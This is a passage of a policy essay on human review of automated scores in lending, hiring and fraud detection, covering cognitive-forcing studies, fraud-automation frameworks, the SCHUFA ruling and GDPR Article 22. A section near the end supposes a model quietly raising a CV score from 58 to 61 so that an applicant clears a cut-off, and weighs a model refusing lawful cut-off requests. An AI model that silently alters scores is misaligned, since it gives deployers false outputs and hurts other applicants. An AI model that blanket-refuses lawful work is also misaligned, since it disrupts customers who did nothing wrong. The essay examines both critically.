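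OpenAI and Anthropic close accounts that break their rules and publish reports about it, mostly on hacking, fraud and political influence campaigns. Such misuse often leaves traces in the text that customers send to the model, but that text usually doesn't show whether a person reviews the model's output. A company may therefore be able to enforce a rule requiring human review only when a customer admits to breaking it or somebody complains.

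The rules may still do some good. If a contract forbids decisions "without human review", a compliance officer can cite it to a manager who wants to dismiss the reviewers. But the cheapest way for that manager to comply is to keep one reviewer who clicks "confirm" without examining the cases.

### Customers who have to certify their purpose

US law has a much stronger rule for credit reports. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 limits who may get a report on a consumer and for what. Acceptable purposes include deciding on a loan, an insurance policy or a job. Before an agency such as Equifax supplies a report, the law takes the customer through several steps:

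1. The customer identifies itself.
2. It certifies the purpose for which it wants the reports, and that it will not use them for any other.
3. The agency makes a reasonable effort to verify both the identity and the purpose of a new customer.
4. If the agency has reasonable grounds to believe that a report will be used for something else, it may not supply it.

Most AI usage policies lack the last two steps. A customer who clicks "I agree" also makes a promise, but the company generally has no legal duty to check whether it is plausible. A credit reporting agency can be penalised for accepting an obvious lie. In 2006 the data broker ChoicePoint agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and $5 million for consumers after identity thieves posing as businesses bought records on more than 163,000 people. According to the Federal Trade Commission, ChoicePoint had overlooked clear warning signs, such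 as applicants who gave a commercial mail drop as their business address. Customers also face penalties, including prison for anyone who knowingly gets a report under false pretences.

An agency also doesn't have to worry about losing customers to a less inquisitive competitor, because the law makes every agency ask.

But certifying a purpose does not prevent automatic decisions. A lender that wants reports for loan decisions has an acceptable purpose, whether its officers read each report or its software refuses everyone below 620. This law was in force the whole time lenders were turning 620 into a cut-off.

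The Act's rules for employers come closer to what an AI developer would need. An employer must certify that it will follow a *procedure*. Before it rejects someone because of a report, it has to give that person a copy and a description of their rights, so that they have a chance to point out mistakes. (The job seekers suing Eightfold argue that the Act already covers its scores.)

A developer could copy this idea by asking each customer to certify who reviews the scores, how many cases each reviewer gets per day and what other evidence the reviewer sees. If a customer certified that three people read every file and then requested 6,000 scores a day, the developer would have reasonable grounds to doubt the certification.

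This should work best for products with a narrow purpose, such as a hiring score. A customer of a general-purpose model may use one account to translate emails, write code and rank applicants, and may not have planned to rank applicants when it signed up. A purpose is also easier to verify at sign-up than a procedure, which may change later if the office is short of staff. The customer would have to recertify periodically, and somebody would have to check. If anyone can download and run a model, there may be no supplier in a position to ask for certification.

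### Why defaults do more than warnings

A default setting applies to every customer who doesn't change it, while a warning works only if the customer reads it, remembers it and acts on it.

Suppose 1,000 companies buy a score that comes with a risky default setting, and 600 of them never change the settings. If 400 companies read a warning and a quarter of those act on it, the warning protects applicants at 100 companies. A safer default would protect applicants at the 600 companies that never change the settings. A bad default, such as an 80% threshold for police, likewise stays in place wherever customers don't change it, and a warning helps only where a customer acts on it.

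A 2019 meta-analysis of 58 experiments by Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average, enough to move an average person to about the 75th percentile of the group without the default. The effect was larger when people saw the default as a recommendation, which is how customers may well see a cut-off chosen by the company that built the model.

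But the effects of defaults varied widely, and some did nothing or backfired. Most of this research also concerns individuals making choices for themselves, such as whether to save for a pension. A bank with a risk department has more reason than they do to check its settings, and more to gain from changing them.

The earlier cases give mixed evidence on default settings. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when leniency was the default recommendation, but many users of Anthropic's programming agent switched off the default that made them approve each command.

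Defaults seem to be strongest when customers don't care much about the setting. Customers who can save money or time by removing a protection will usually find out how to do it. A mandatory review of every case takes staff time every day, so a developer should expect many customers to turn it off if they can.

A single default also has to suit different kinds of customers. Amazon sold the same service to the police and to people sorting holiday photos. An 80% threshold is fine for holiday photos, where a wrong match does no harm. If a developer asked customers how they planned to use the service, as a credit reporting agency must, it could choose a default to suit each use. Police would start at 99% and would have to lower the threshold themselves, and the developer would have a record if they did.

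## Which designs keep a person deciding, and when is open automation better?

Even when review is mandatory, an officer may confirm 199 files out of 200. To keep her deciding, the deployer has to change the review itself, for example when she sees the score or which files she gets. Some of the changes researchers have tried make people less likely to follow bad advice, but they rarely raise overall accuracy by much, and they use staff time that the deployer probably bought the score to save.

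### Judging the case before seeing the score

An officer who sees "refuse" before she opens a file may read the payslips looking for reasons to refuse. If the software hides the score until she has recorded her own view, she at least has to notice when the two differ.

In an early experiment on this idea, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions but misidentified the key ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to complete a "cognitive forcing" step first, which meant either making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion straight away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing step.

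| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

(The last row follows from the other two and is approximate.)

The forcing steps raised accuracy by 19 points on the meals the AI got wrong but apparently lowered it by about 5 points on the others, which were three times as common, so overall accuracy hardly changed. With the same gain and loss, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than 5 ÷ (5 + 19), or about 21%, of the time. This threshold is rough because the 5-point loss may be partly chance. Forcing steps should help most when a score is often wrong, or when following a wrong score does much more harm than ignoring a right one.

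Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a clearer benefit among trainee teachers in China. Two groups of 80 chose a teaching plan, and a reason for it, in 12 classroom scenarios. In the six scenarios where the AI's recommendation was misleading, trainees who made their own choice before seeing it had about 90% higher odds of a fully correct answer than those who saw it first, and 60% lower odds of copying it completely.

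When the advice was good, people had 18% lower odds of answering correctly if they judged first. That could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 40% lower to 13% higher. But half the advice in the experiment was bad, far more than most deployers would tolerate. If most of the advice were good, even a small loss could cancel the benefit of judging first.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the preprint of a study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026. It describes how 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors judged pictures of skin conditions with an AI's help. Some people saw the AI's view first, and others gave their own first. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was also right. Showing the AI's view first raised the share of deferential people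 among the public by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but this increase was not statistically significant after adjustment. The largest increase among doctors was 19 points, in the group that also saw a language model's explanation.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes this as a weak point in doctors' resistance to bad advice, and Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, suggests making users commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The suggestion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than these accounts imply. The study split the doctors among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference is about four doctors. Doctors who could not have diagnosed the cases the AI got wrong would also count as deferential, even if they had not followed its advice. Final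 accuracy was about the same whether doctors gave a diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's.

Doctors may even do better if they see good advice first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better. The researchers hadn't planted any errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the doctors had less to gain from forming their own opinion first.

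The transcripts from this trial also suggested that when the AI saw the doctor's opinion first, its analysis drifted towards that opinion, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. A developer who wants two separate opinions should therefore generate the score before the AI receives the reviewer's view.

Showing reviewers advice only when they ask for it seems to achieve less. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 80 people decide whether two photos showed the same person, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When the advice was optional, people asked for it on about 27% of the pairs. They followed it more often than when it was always shown, and their overall accuracy was no better.

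Judging first also takes time. It added about a minute per case in the trial by Everett and colleagues. That difference could be due to chance, but an extra minute on each of 200 files a day adds up to more than three hours. An officer who doesn't have that time can type "refuse" into every file to make the score appear. The deployer could at least see this in its records, because her first answers would all be the same. If she answers honestly, the deployer can see how often the score changed her mind, which is a much better measure of its influence than the override rate.

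### Reasons and ranges

Another option is to give the reviewer an explanation along with the score. The explanation might expose a bad recommendation, because the reviewer can see that the reasons don't fit the case, but it might also make the recommendation more persuasive.

When people know little about the subject, explanations seem to work mainly by persuasion. In the skin study, members of the public decided whether a mole was cancerous, with help from an AI that was right about 10 of every 12 pictures. Seeing the AI's prediction and confidence level raised their accuracy by 8.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. With an explanation from a language model, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss was 21.1. Explanations made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, so they helped overall only because it was usually right.

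Wrong advice barely lowered the doctors' accuracy, with or without an explanation, but their first diagnosis without the AI was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Expertise probably also helped, since medical students relied on the AI more than doctors did on the same task. The explanations did not detectably improve the doctors' accuracy. It rose by 17.7 points with them and by 25.8 with the prediction alone, but DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that this difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did help doctors judge when they were likely to be right.

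*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. If the AI tells a loan officer that "the form gives an income of £3,000 but the payslip shows £1,900", she can check this in seconds, whereas "this applicant resembles others who defaulted" gives her nothing to check.

Splitting a decision into narrow questions may help for the same reason. If a defendant ignores a lawsuit, a US court can rule for the plaintiff by default, but someone must first check that the case meets a list of requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that made a recommendation on each requirement. People working alone did worse than the assistant on every requirement. People working with it followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them,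 and they did better than the assistant alone on most requirements.

A range could also show that a score doesn't settle the case. If the loan officer saw "9% to 21%" instead of "14%", she would know that the score could fall under any of her employer's three labels: approve, refer or refuse. An exam board that saw "19 to 21" would know that the score could be on either side of the pass mark of 20.

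There is little evidence that reviewers use such information well. In *To Trust or to Think*, showing people the AI's confidence when it was unsure worked no better than giving them only an explanation. Kokje and colleagues cite three earlier face-matching studies in which similarity scores did not reduce people's reliance on wrong advice. These studies tested single numbers, so a range that visibly crosses a cut-off might do better. A range is easy to show, but software that needs a single number can still use the midpoint to refuse a case automatically.

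### A written reason for agreeing

Many procedures make it easier to agree with a score than to disagree, as Kentucky's bail law and Croydon's checks on visa decisions did. Requiring a written reason for every decision would remove this difference.

In the earlier formula, a reviewer is better off disagreeing with an output when *q* × *F* is more than *K*, where *q* is the chance that the output is wrong, *F* is what she loses by following a wrong output and *K* is what she loses by disagreeing. If she also loses *A* by agreeing, whether or not the output is right, the threshold falls to *K* − *A*. If both choices require only a short note, *K* − *A* is zero and a slight doubt is enough. But if *K* includes a risk of losing her job, requiring a note when she agrees won't change much.

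Nobody seems to have tested this rule directly against one that asks only for reasons to disagree, but Yan's experiment with trainee teachers provides some indirect evidence. All the trainees had to choose a reason for their plan, whether or not they agreed with the AI. Those who saw the recommendation first were still much more likely to copy a misleading one completely, including its reason.

A reviewer who must justify agreement may paste in the model's explanation. That would be harder if she had to cite a fact from the file that the model's output didn't mention. A manager could also check a sample of those facts. At a minute per note, the notes for 200 files would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, so the rule only makes sense if the employer also reduces the number of files.

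### Leaving uncertain cases to people

If a model can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong, software can handle the rest and people can spend more time on the difficult ones. The radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar suggested that AI read the scans it is confident about and that doctors read the rest, using AI help only when they are unsure, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, AI help did not raise average accuracy, because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Its advice helped most when the AI was confident and the doctor wasn't, and did harm when the AI was uncertain.

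This depends on the model's confidence being a reliable guide to whether its answer is right. About a fifth of the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave with 100% confidence were wrong. Chandrasekaran trained a model to answer YES, NO or TBD (evidence insufficient), and it got 83% of 44,597 test cases right. It did a little worse on TBD, the answer for cases it should leave to someone else, than on YES or NO.

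In the experiment with invented job interviews, Alsayed tried another way to find unreliable verdicts. A language model assessed three wordings of the same answer. If the wordings really meant the same thing, the code acted only when all three got the same "advance" or "do not advance" verdict. Otherwise it deferred all three.

In a first round of 216 answers, this check deferred 26 extra verdicts, 11 of which disagreed with the reference verdict. Deferring 26 verdicts at random would have caught only about 3 or 4 disagreements. The check was far less useful in the final test of another 216 answers, where only one of the 11 verdicts it deferred disagreed with the reference. The other ten were the "advance" verdicts in five sets of three wordings, where the third wording got "defer" but the reference was "advance" for all three. The reference verdicts also came mostly from AI, so some of the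 ten may have deserved a second look.

Alsayed also warns that deferring a case is not the same as effective human oversight. Somebody has to be responsible for the deferred cases and able to get more evidence, and candidates need a way to challenge the result. The version with the stability check deferred about 15% of the answers in the final test. For an employer with 2,000 applicants, that would be about 300 people, or 50 hours of reading at ten minutes each. If nobody has 50 hours, the job will go to someone else before anyone reviews the deferred applicants, even though the software never rejected them.

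### Automatic action only where recent checks support it

Deng's framework for fraud teams starts by sending every payment to an analyst. Software may take over a band of scores only after random checks show that this is safe enough:

1. Managers set limits, for example that no more than 2% of automatically approved payments may be fraudulent and no more than 5% of automatically blocked ones may be legitimate.
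2. Analysts check a random sample of payments, including some that software would otherwise handle alone.
3. For each band of scores, the framework calculates the highest error rate that is reasonably consistent with the results, then adds an allowance for how much the risk may have changed since the checks.
4. If the total is within the limit, software may act alone on that band. Analysts decide everything else.

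A simplified calculation shows how many checks this takes. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random checks would be 0.98 to the power *n*. This falls below 5% at 149 checks, so 149 checks without an error would justify automation under a 2% limit. If the error rate might have risen by 0.75 percentage points since the checks, we would need to establish that it was below 1.25% at the time, which takes 239 checks without an error. Deng's requirements are stricter because testing many bands on many days makes it more likely that an unsafe one is approved by luck.

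The framework also produces a record of why software was allowed to act. In a simulation with real online payments, one day's record listed 6,643 completed checks, which were 15 days old on average and had found 85 errors. The highest plausible error rate was 1.906%, just within the 2% limit, so software could approve payments with scores up to 0.0373. It approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments and left 490 to analysts, who also checked 308 of the automatic approvals to provide evidence for later. Of the automatic approvals, 1.48% turned out to be fraudulent.

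The software was not allowed to block anything that day. Of the three main datasets, only the one on blockchain transactions ever produced enough evidence for automatic blocking, perhaps because few payments score high enough to provide a large sample. An organisation that has shown it can safely approve low-risk cases automatically still needs separate evidence before it automatically refuses high-risk ones.

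Random checks take analysts' time, but doing too few can increase their total work. In the online payment data, analysts who checked 5% of payments at random had to review 27% in total, because there wasn't enough evidence to automate more. Checking 10% at random reduced the total to 23%, while checking 30% raised it to 38%.

The allowance for change is the weakest part. If managers assume that the risk can rise by 2.5% of the limit each day (0.05 percentage points here), the automated share of online payments falls from 84% to about 5%. Deng found that the past data were too sparse to show which allowance was right. A manager who wants more automation can therefore assume that the risk won't rise, though that assumption would at least be on record.

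Refusals are also harder to check outside fraud detection. An analyst can often find out whether a blocked payment was legitimate, but a lender would have to approve some high-risk applicants at random, and accept the losses, to learn whether they would repay. Whoever checks the refusals should not see the score, or the audit may repeat the score's mistakes.

### When a language model's instructions mention the cut-off

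All these designs need the deployer's cooperation. The developer of a language model could also train it to respond differently when its instructions show that a score will trigger a rejection. Suppose an employer asks for a single score from 1 to 100 for each CV and mentions that it rejects anyone below 60. The model is about to give one applicant 58, but on another run it might have given 63.

The model could state its uncertainty. Xu told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes be able to say, "You should not rely heavily on this answer". But if the employer's software uses only the number, nobody will see the warning. The model could instead request human review in a separate field, which helps if the employer has set up a way to handle those cases. Or it could describe what the CV does and doesn't show instead of giving a bare score. The employer's software would then probably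 stop working, so somebody would have to look at the case.

AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave and can use them to train the models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that *Claude's Constitution* plays a crucial role in training Anthropic's models. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of a model's errors. But OpenAI also tells the model to obey developers' instructions unless they fall into specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer.

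OpenAI describes most of the Model Spec as guidelines that users and developers can override. "Express uncertainty" was one of these in the February 2025 version, according to a list by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). So an employer who asks for only a number will probably get only a number. The companies' usage policies require human review for some such decisions, but a model's instructions usually don't show whether anyone reviews the result.

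Neither company seems to have published a test of what its models do in this situation. A researcher could easily run one by giving a model the same 500 CVs with and without the sentence about the cut-off, then comparing how often it adds a warning or asks for review. The researcher should also compare the scores, because a model trained to avoid causing refusals might raise the 58 to 61 without mentioning it. The applicant would benefit, but the employer would get a false score and another applicant might lose an interview, so it would be better for the model to openly refuse to score the CV.

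There are good reasons not to train models to refuse, though. Many automatic cut-offs are lawful and sensible, such as a pass mark for an online quiz. Suppose 1,000 customers mention a cut-off in their requests, and 200 of them use it to make serious decisions without real review. A model that refused all these requests would disrupt the 800 customers who had done nothing wrong. The other 200 could delete the sentence that mentions the cut-off and apply it in their own code, as Alsayed's experiment did from the start, or switch to a model they can download and run themselves. The developer would then lose the most useful sign of a gate in its logs.

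Putting a request for review in a separate field is probably the best compromise, because it doesn't break anyone's software and gives customers less reason to hide their cut-offs. If the field is on by default, the developer also has a record when a customer switches it off. But a determined employer could still reject everyone who scores below 60.

### The case for automating openly

If a reviewer almost never changes the outcome, removing her might make the process more honest. An organisation could say openly that software decides certain cases, test how often the software is wrong, tell people when it has refused them and why, and let them appeal to someone with time to read the file.

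Some required reviews give people too little time to check an AI's work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to check the marks. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The paper draws on a theory that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough knowledge to spot errors, control over one's own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. Someone with 15 seconds per answer is unlikely to learn enough to spot errors, and may soon lose motivation.

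The best-known critique of such requirements is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to justify flawed algorithms, because involving a person makes the algorithms look safe. An official who signs off on a result can then take the blame for a system she had little power to correct.

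Green wants agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate in the first place and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, with public review of both. His critique is a strong argument against relying on nominal review, but he doesn't conclude that software should make more decisions. Instead of automating a decision, an agency that accepts his critique can stop using the score for it or pay for a proper review.

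Open automation worked better than nominal review for Anthropic's programming agent, for example, because the automatic checker blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did.

For refusals, the better design depends heavily on how many people appeal. Suppose a lender's software marks 1,000 applications for refusal, 300 of them wrongly, and the lender has 50 hours of staff time. If staff review every file, they have three minutes for each and might catch 10% of the wrong refusals, which is 30. If the lender refuses all 1,000 automatically, staff can use the 50 hours for appeals. Suppose 25% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and 5% of the others. Staff then have 110 appeals and about 27 minutes for each. If they correct 80% of the wrong refusals among them, 60 people get their loans, twice as many as when staff review every file.

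The two arrangements do equally well when 12.5% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal (300 × 12.5% × 80% = 30). Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the Medicare Advantage denials described earlier, which is close to that rate. If applicants appealed at the 0.2% rate reported for another kind of US health plan, the lender would correct less than one wrong refusal. An organisation that wants to automate openly should therefore measure who appeals, and check a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenges.

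Appeals also come too late for some harms. A family can challenge a suspended Child Benefit payment, but by then they may already have missed the rent. The dialysis patient in Nevada could not have appealed against a large dose of fluid. The people who most need to appeal may also be too ill to do so or may not understand the letter.

A rule also can't use facts it wasn't given. If important evidence often appears only in a conversation or a document that the software can't read, publishing the error rate doesn't help a person whose case the rule gets wrong. Automation would also remove the good reviewers along with those who review in name only, including the subset of judges whom *Man and machine* (2026) describes as outperforming algorithmic recommendations.

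The argument for open automation is weakest when the organisation itself has reduced human review to a formality. A manager could give staff 200 files a day, point out that they never disagree with the score, and propose replacing them with software. Before anyone accepts that proposal, someone should give a few reviewers a random sample of files without the scores, allow enough time to review them properly, and count how many wrong refusals they find. HMRC already had evidence of this kind from the payroll check in its pilot. Restoring that check as a step before payments stopped probably helped families more than an open announcement that software would suspend their payments would have.

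## When does the law treat a score as the decision?

EU data protection law limits the decisions that software can make alone, so a lender may have an officer confirm refusals based on a score to try to avoid those limits. Whether the limits still apply depends on which step counts as the decision and on what the officer does.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. A person subject to one can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can also give their own view, contest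 the result and ask for a human to step in.

### The SCHUFA judgment

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a rough outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

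The data protection authority in the state of Hesse refused to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's top court, whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. In December 2023, in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges said yes. They went through three conditions:

1. There has to be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability.
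2. The decision has to be solely automated. SCHUFA's calculation was, and nobody disputed it.
3. It has to affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when someone applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

If a bank "draws strongly" on a credit bureau's score, and it plays a "determining role" in who gets credit, the law treats the bureau as making a decision when it calculates the score.

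The judges also worried that splitting the work between two companies would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling makes this kind of scoring unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. German law permits credit scoring under certain conditions, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because the law regulates only the use of scores, not their creation.

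The second condition concerns only how SCHUFA produces the score, so a bank employee's signature on the refusal does not affect whether it is met. The judges did not ask what the bank's staff did with OQ's file. At least the company that makes the score cannot avoid the condition by pointing to a nominal review at the bank.

But "in almost all cases" describes an override rate for low scores, which doesn't show whether the score caused the refusals. Suppose two banks each refuse 97% of applicants who score just below 80. At the first, software refuses them, and only 25% of applicants just above 80 are refused. At the second, which is very strict, officers read every file and also refuse 94% of applicants just above 80. Near that cut-off, the score determines the outcome in most cases at the first bank and in hardly any at the second. A court that looked only at low scores would treat the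 two banks alike, but the jump test would distinguish them.

### The same score, a decision at one bank and not at another

Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) gives OQ's score as 85.96%. If that was her estimated chance of paying, her risk of not paying was about 14%. The first loan applicant described earlier had the same risk and got the loan after an officer read the file. A lender with an automatic cut-off at 10% would have refused it. On the CJEU's reasoning, the developer that calculated the 14% made a decision about the applicant if the lender applied the automatic cut-off, but probably not if an officer read the file, even though the developer did the same thing in both cases.

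Genicot welcomes the judgment but thinks it will be difficult to apply. A credit bureau has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, so it needs to know in advance whether its score will count as one. Banks, landlords, employers and insurers all buy these scores, and each may use them differently. They can also change how they use them without telling anyone, as HMRC did when its workshop moved the payroll check.

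He suggests treating every credit bureau score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which people can get their score and the main factors that lowered it, whatever anyone plans to do with it. That would solve the problem of explanations, but it seems less suitable for the prohibition. If every score were a decision, the law would by default forbid even a score that a careful officer treats as one piece of evidence among ten. The American rule avoids this because it gives people the information without banning the score.

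### How courts have used the ruling

PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes two ways German courts have dealt with a scoring company that doesn't know, or says it doesn't know, what its customers do with its scores. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that SCHUFA's score had a determining influence, because the company is central to the credit market and customers pay for the score. SCHUFA failed to rebut this presumption, and the court awarded €3,000 to the claimant, who had evidence of specific refusals. The regional court in Leipzig went further and held that an abstract risk of determining influence was enough.

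IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that the regional court in Bremen also ruled against SCHUFA and awarded €1,000 to a man who had been unable to rent a home or get insurance. None of these courts binds the others.

The Bayreuth approach has the useful side effect of giving developers a reason to learn how customers use their scores, which they may otherwise prefer not to know. Because the approach presumes that the score decides, a developer can win only with evidence that customers really weigh other things, so it has a reason to ask them for refusal rates on either side of a cut-off. The Leipzig approach gives developers no such reason, because even good evidence about actual practice might not remove an abstract risk.

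In September 2025 Austria's data protection authority barred the credit bureau KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's score for use in automated decisions without consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The order covers only that complainant and that use, so it doesn't stop KSV1870 from selling scores to customers who use them as advice.

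Other rulings concern what a scorer must explain. *Explaining credit scores* (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025) discusses an Austrian woman who was refused an extension of her mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data. A company can't simply refuse to give one by claiming a trade secret, because a court or regulator has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Courts have since ordered explanations from SCHUFA in Germany and KSV1870 in Austria, according to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

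SCHUFA can explain why OQ got a score of 85.96%, but that explanation may leave out what mattered most, which is why the score wasn't enough. Only the lender can explain that.

### What a reviewer has to do

A deployer that builds its own score can't claim that another company made the decision, so it usually claims that its staff did. Under official EU guidelines on Article 22, a reviewer who merely accepts the output is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. Palmiotto adds that national regulators look at the whole organisation, including training, reporting lines and who approves what. She considers SCHUFA an easy case because the facts showed that banks left little room for discretion, and she expects the "determining role" test to be much harder to apply elsewhere.

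*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) collects several decisions about human reviewers. In 2021, a Portuguese university planned to use software that watched students through their webcams during exams and scored how likely they were to be cheating. Professors would then decide whether to investigate. The university argued that people would still make the decision, but the data protection authority disagreed. The professors had no guidance on what the scores meant and no criteria for disagreeing with them, so the authority expected that they would usually confirm the software's results.

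This reasoning doesn't depend on how often professors override the score. The authority examined the procedure before anyone used it and asked what a professor who saw a score of, say, 70 could base a decision on. An organisation could fix the problem the authority identified by writing better guidance, but it would need other evidence to show that professors followed it.

Spain's authority accepted the human role in two other cases. In 2021 it found that Caixabank employees used their own judgement when they made credit and pricing decisions from customer profiles, so Article 22 did not apply. It still fined the bank €6 million for telling customers too little about the profiles and relying on invalid consent. In 2022 it accepted that staff at the dating app Grindr analysed automated signals before they removed content or blocked accounts. Mike suggests that regulators should now examine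 such claims more closely, since a service that handles millions of items a day may not have enough staff to judge each item independently.

He also cites a stricter proposal by the legal scholar Sarra, under which the organisation must prove that a person intervened in the individual case in a way that would have altered the outcome. Putting the burden of proof on the organisation makes sense, because it has the records. But taken literally, the proposal would not count a review in which an officer read the whole file and agreed with the score. It would be fairer to ask whether she could have found a reason to disagree and acted on it.

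Mike is right that the SCHUFA judgment broadly supports this line of cases, but the CJEU didn't set a standard for reviewers. It didn't need one because it treated SCHUFA's calculation of the score as the decision.

Palmiotto argues that automatic approvals also count as automated decisions under Article 22, because it covers any legal or significant effect, while the parallel EU law for police mentions only adverse ones. The EU's travel authorisation system, ETIAS, is designed to approve travellers automatically unless their details match a database entry or risk profile, in which case an official decides. On her reading, those approvals are automated decisions. A lender that automates only its approvals would therefore also need one of Article 22's exceptions, although few successful applicants are likely to complain.

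Another question is whether several small automated steps can together amount to a decision. Mike argues that they can, even if each would be trivial alone. He distinguishes not being selected on one occasion, which he considers too minor, from a flag or lower ranking that persists and affects a person's later opportunities. By that standard, an applicant who ranks 41st for one job would have no claim under Article 22, but an applicant whom a shared system marks as a poor candidate for every later job might.

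### Article 22 may change, but hasn't yet

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal rewrites the article as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal also widens the exception for contracts. According to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if the organisation could have reached it some other way.

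National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have resisted part of this. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions but accepts the change on contracts. A May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

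The change on contracts could matter a lot to lenders. At present, someone can argue that automatic refusal isn't necessary because a loan officer could have read the file. That argument would fail under the new wording. Applicants would keep the right to ask for a person to intervene afterwards, so their protection would depend much more on how many of them ask.

None of this is law, and in December 2026 the old Article 22 still applies. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), which is due in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

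### The AI Act starts with the purpose

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by what they are for. It lists purposes that count as high-risk, including recruitment, assessing people's creditworthiness and examining visa applications. The purpose is the one that the developer states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. (The Act calls the developer the "provider".)

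A system with a listed purpose can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The Act names four situations in which this may be so, including when the system performs a "preparatory task", such as translating or indexing files. The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, finances or performance at work. Nearly every hiring or credit score does this, so a vendor can rarely exempt one by describing its advisory role as a preparatory task.

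So if an EU country used a visa tool like the British one, saying it was "only used to allocate applications" would be a poor defence under the Act. The tool might still fall outside the Act, which doesn't cover simple programs that only apply rules written by people, because the British tool used a decision tree. Article 22 does cover such programs. Mike gives the example of Svea Ekonomi, a lender that automatically excluded loan applicants by age. Finland's regulator applied Article 22 although the "algorithm" was a single age limit.

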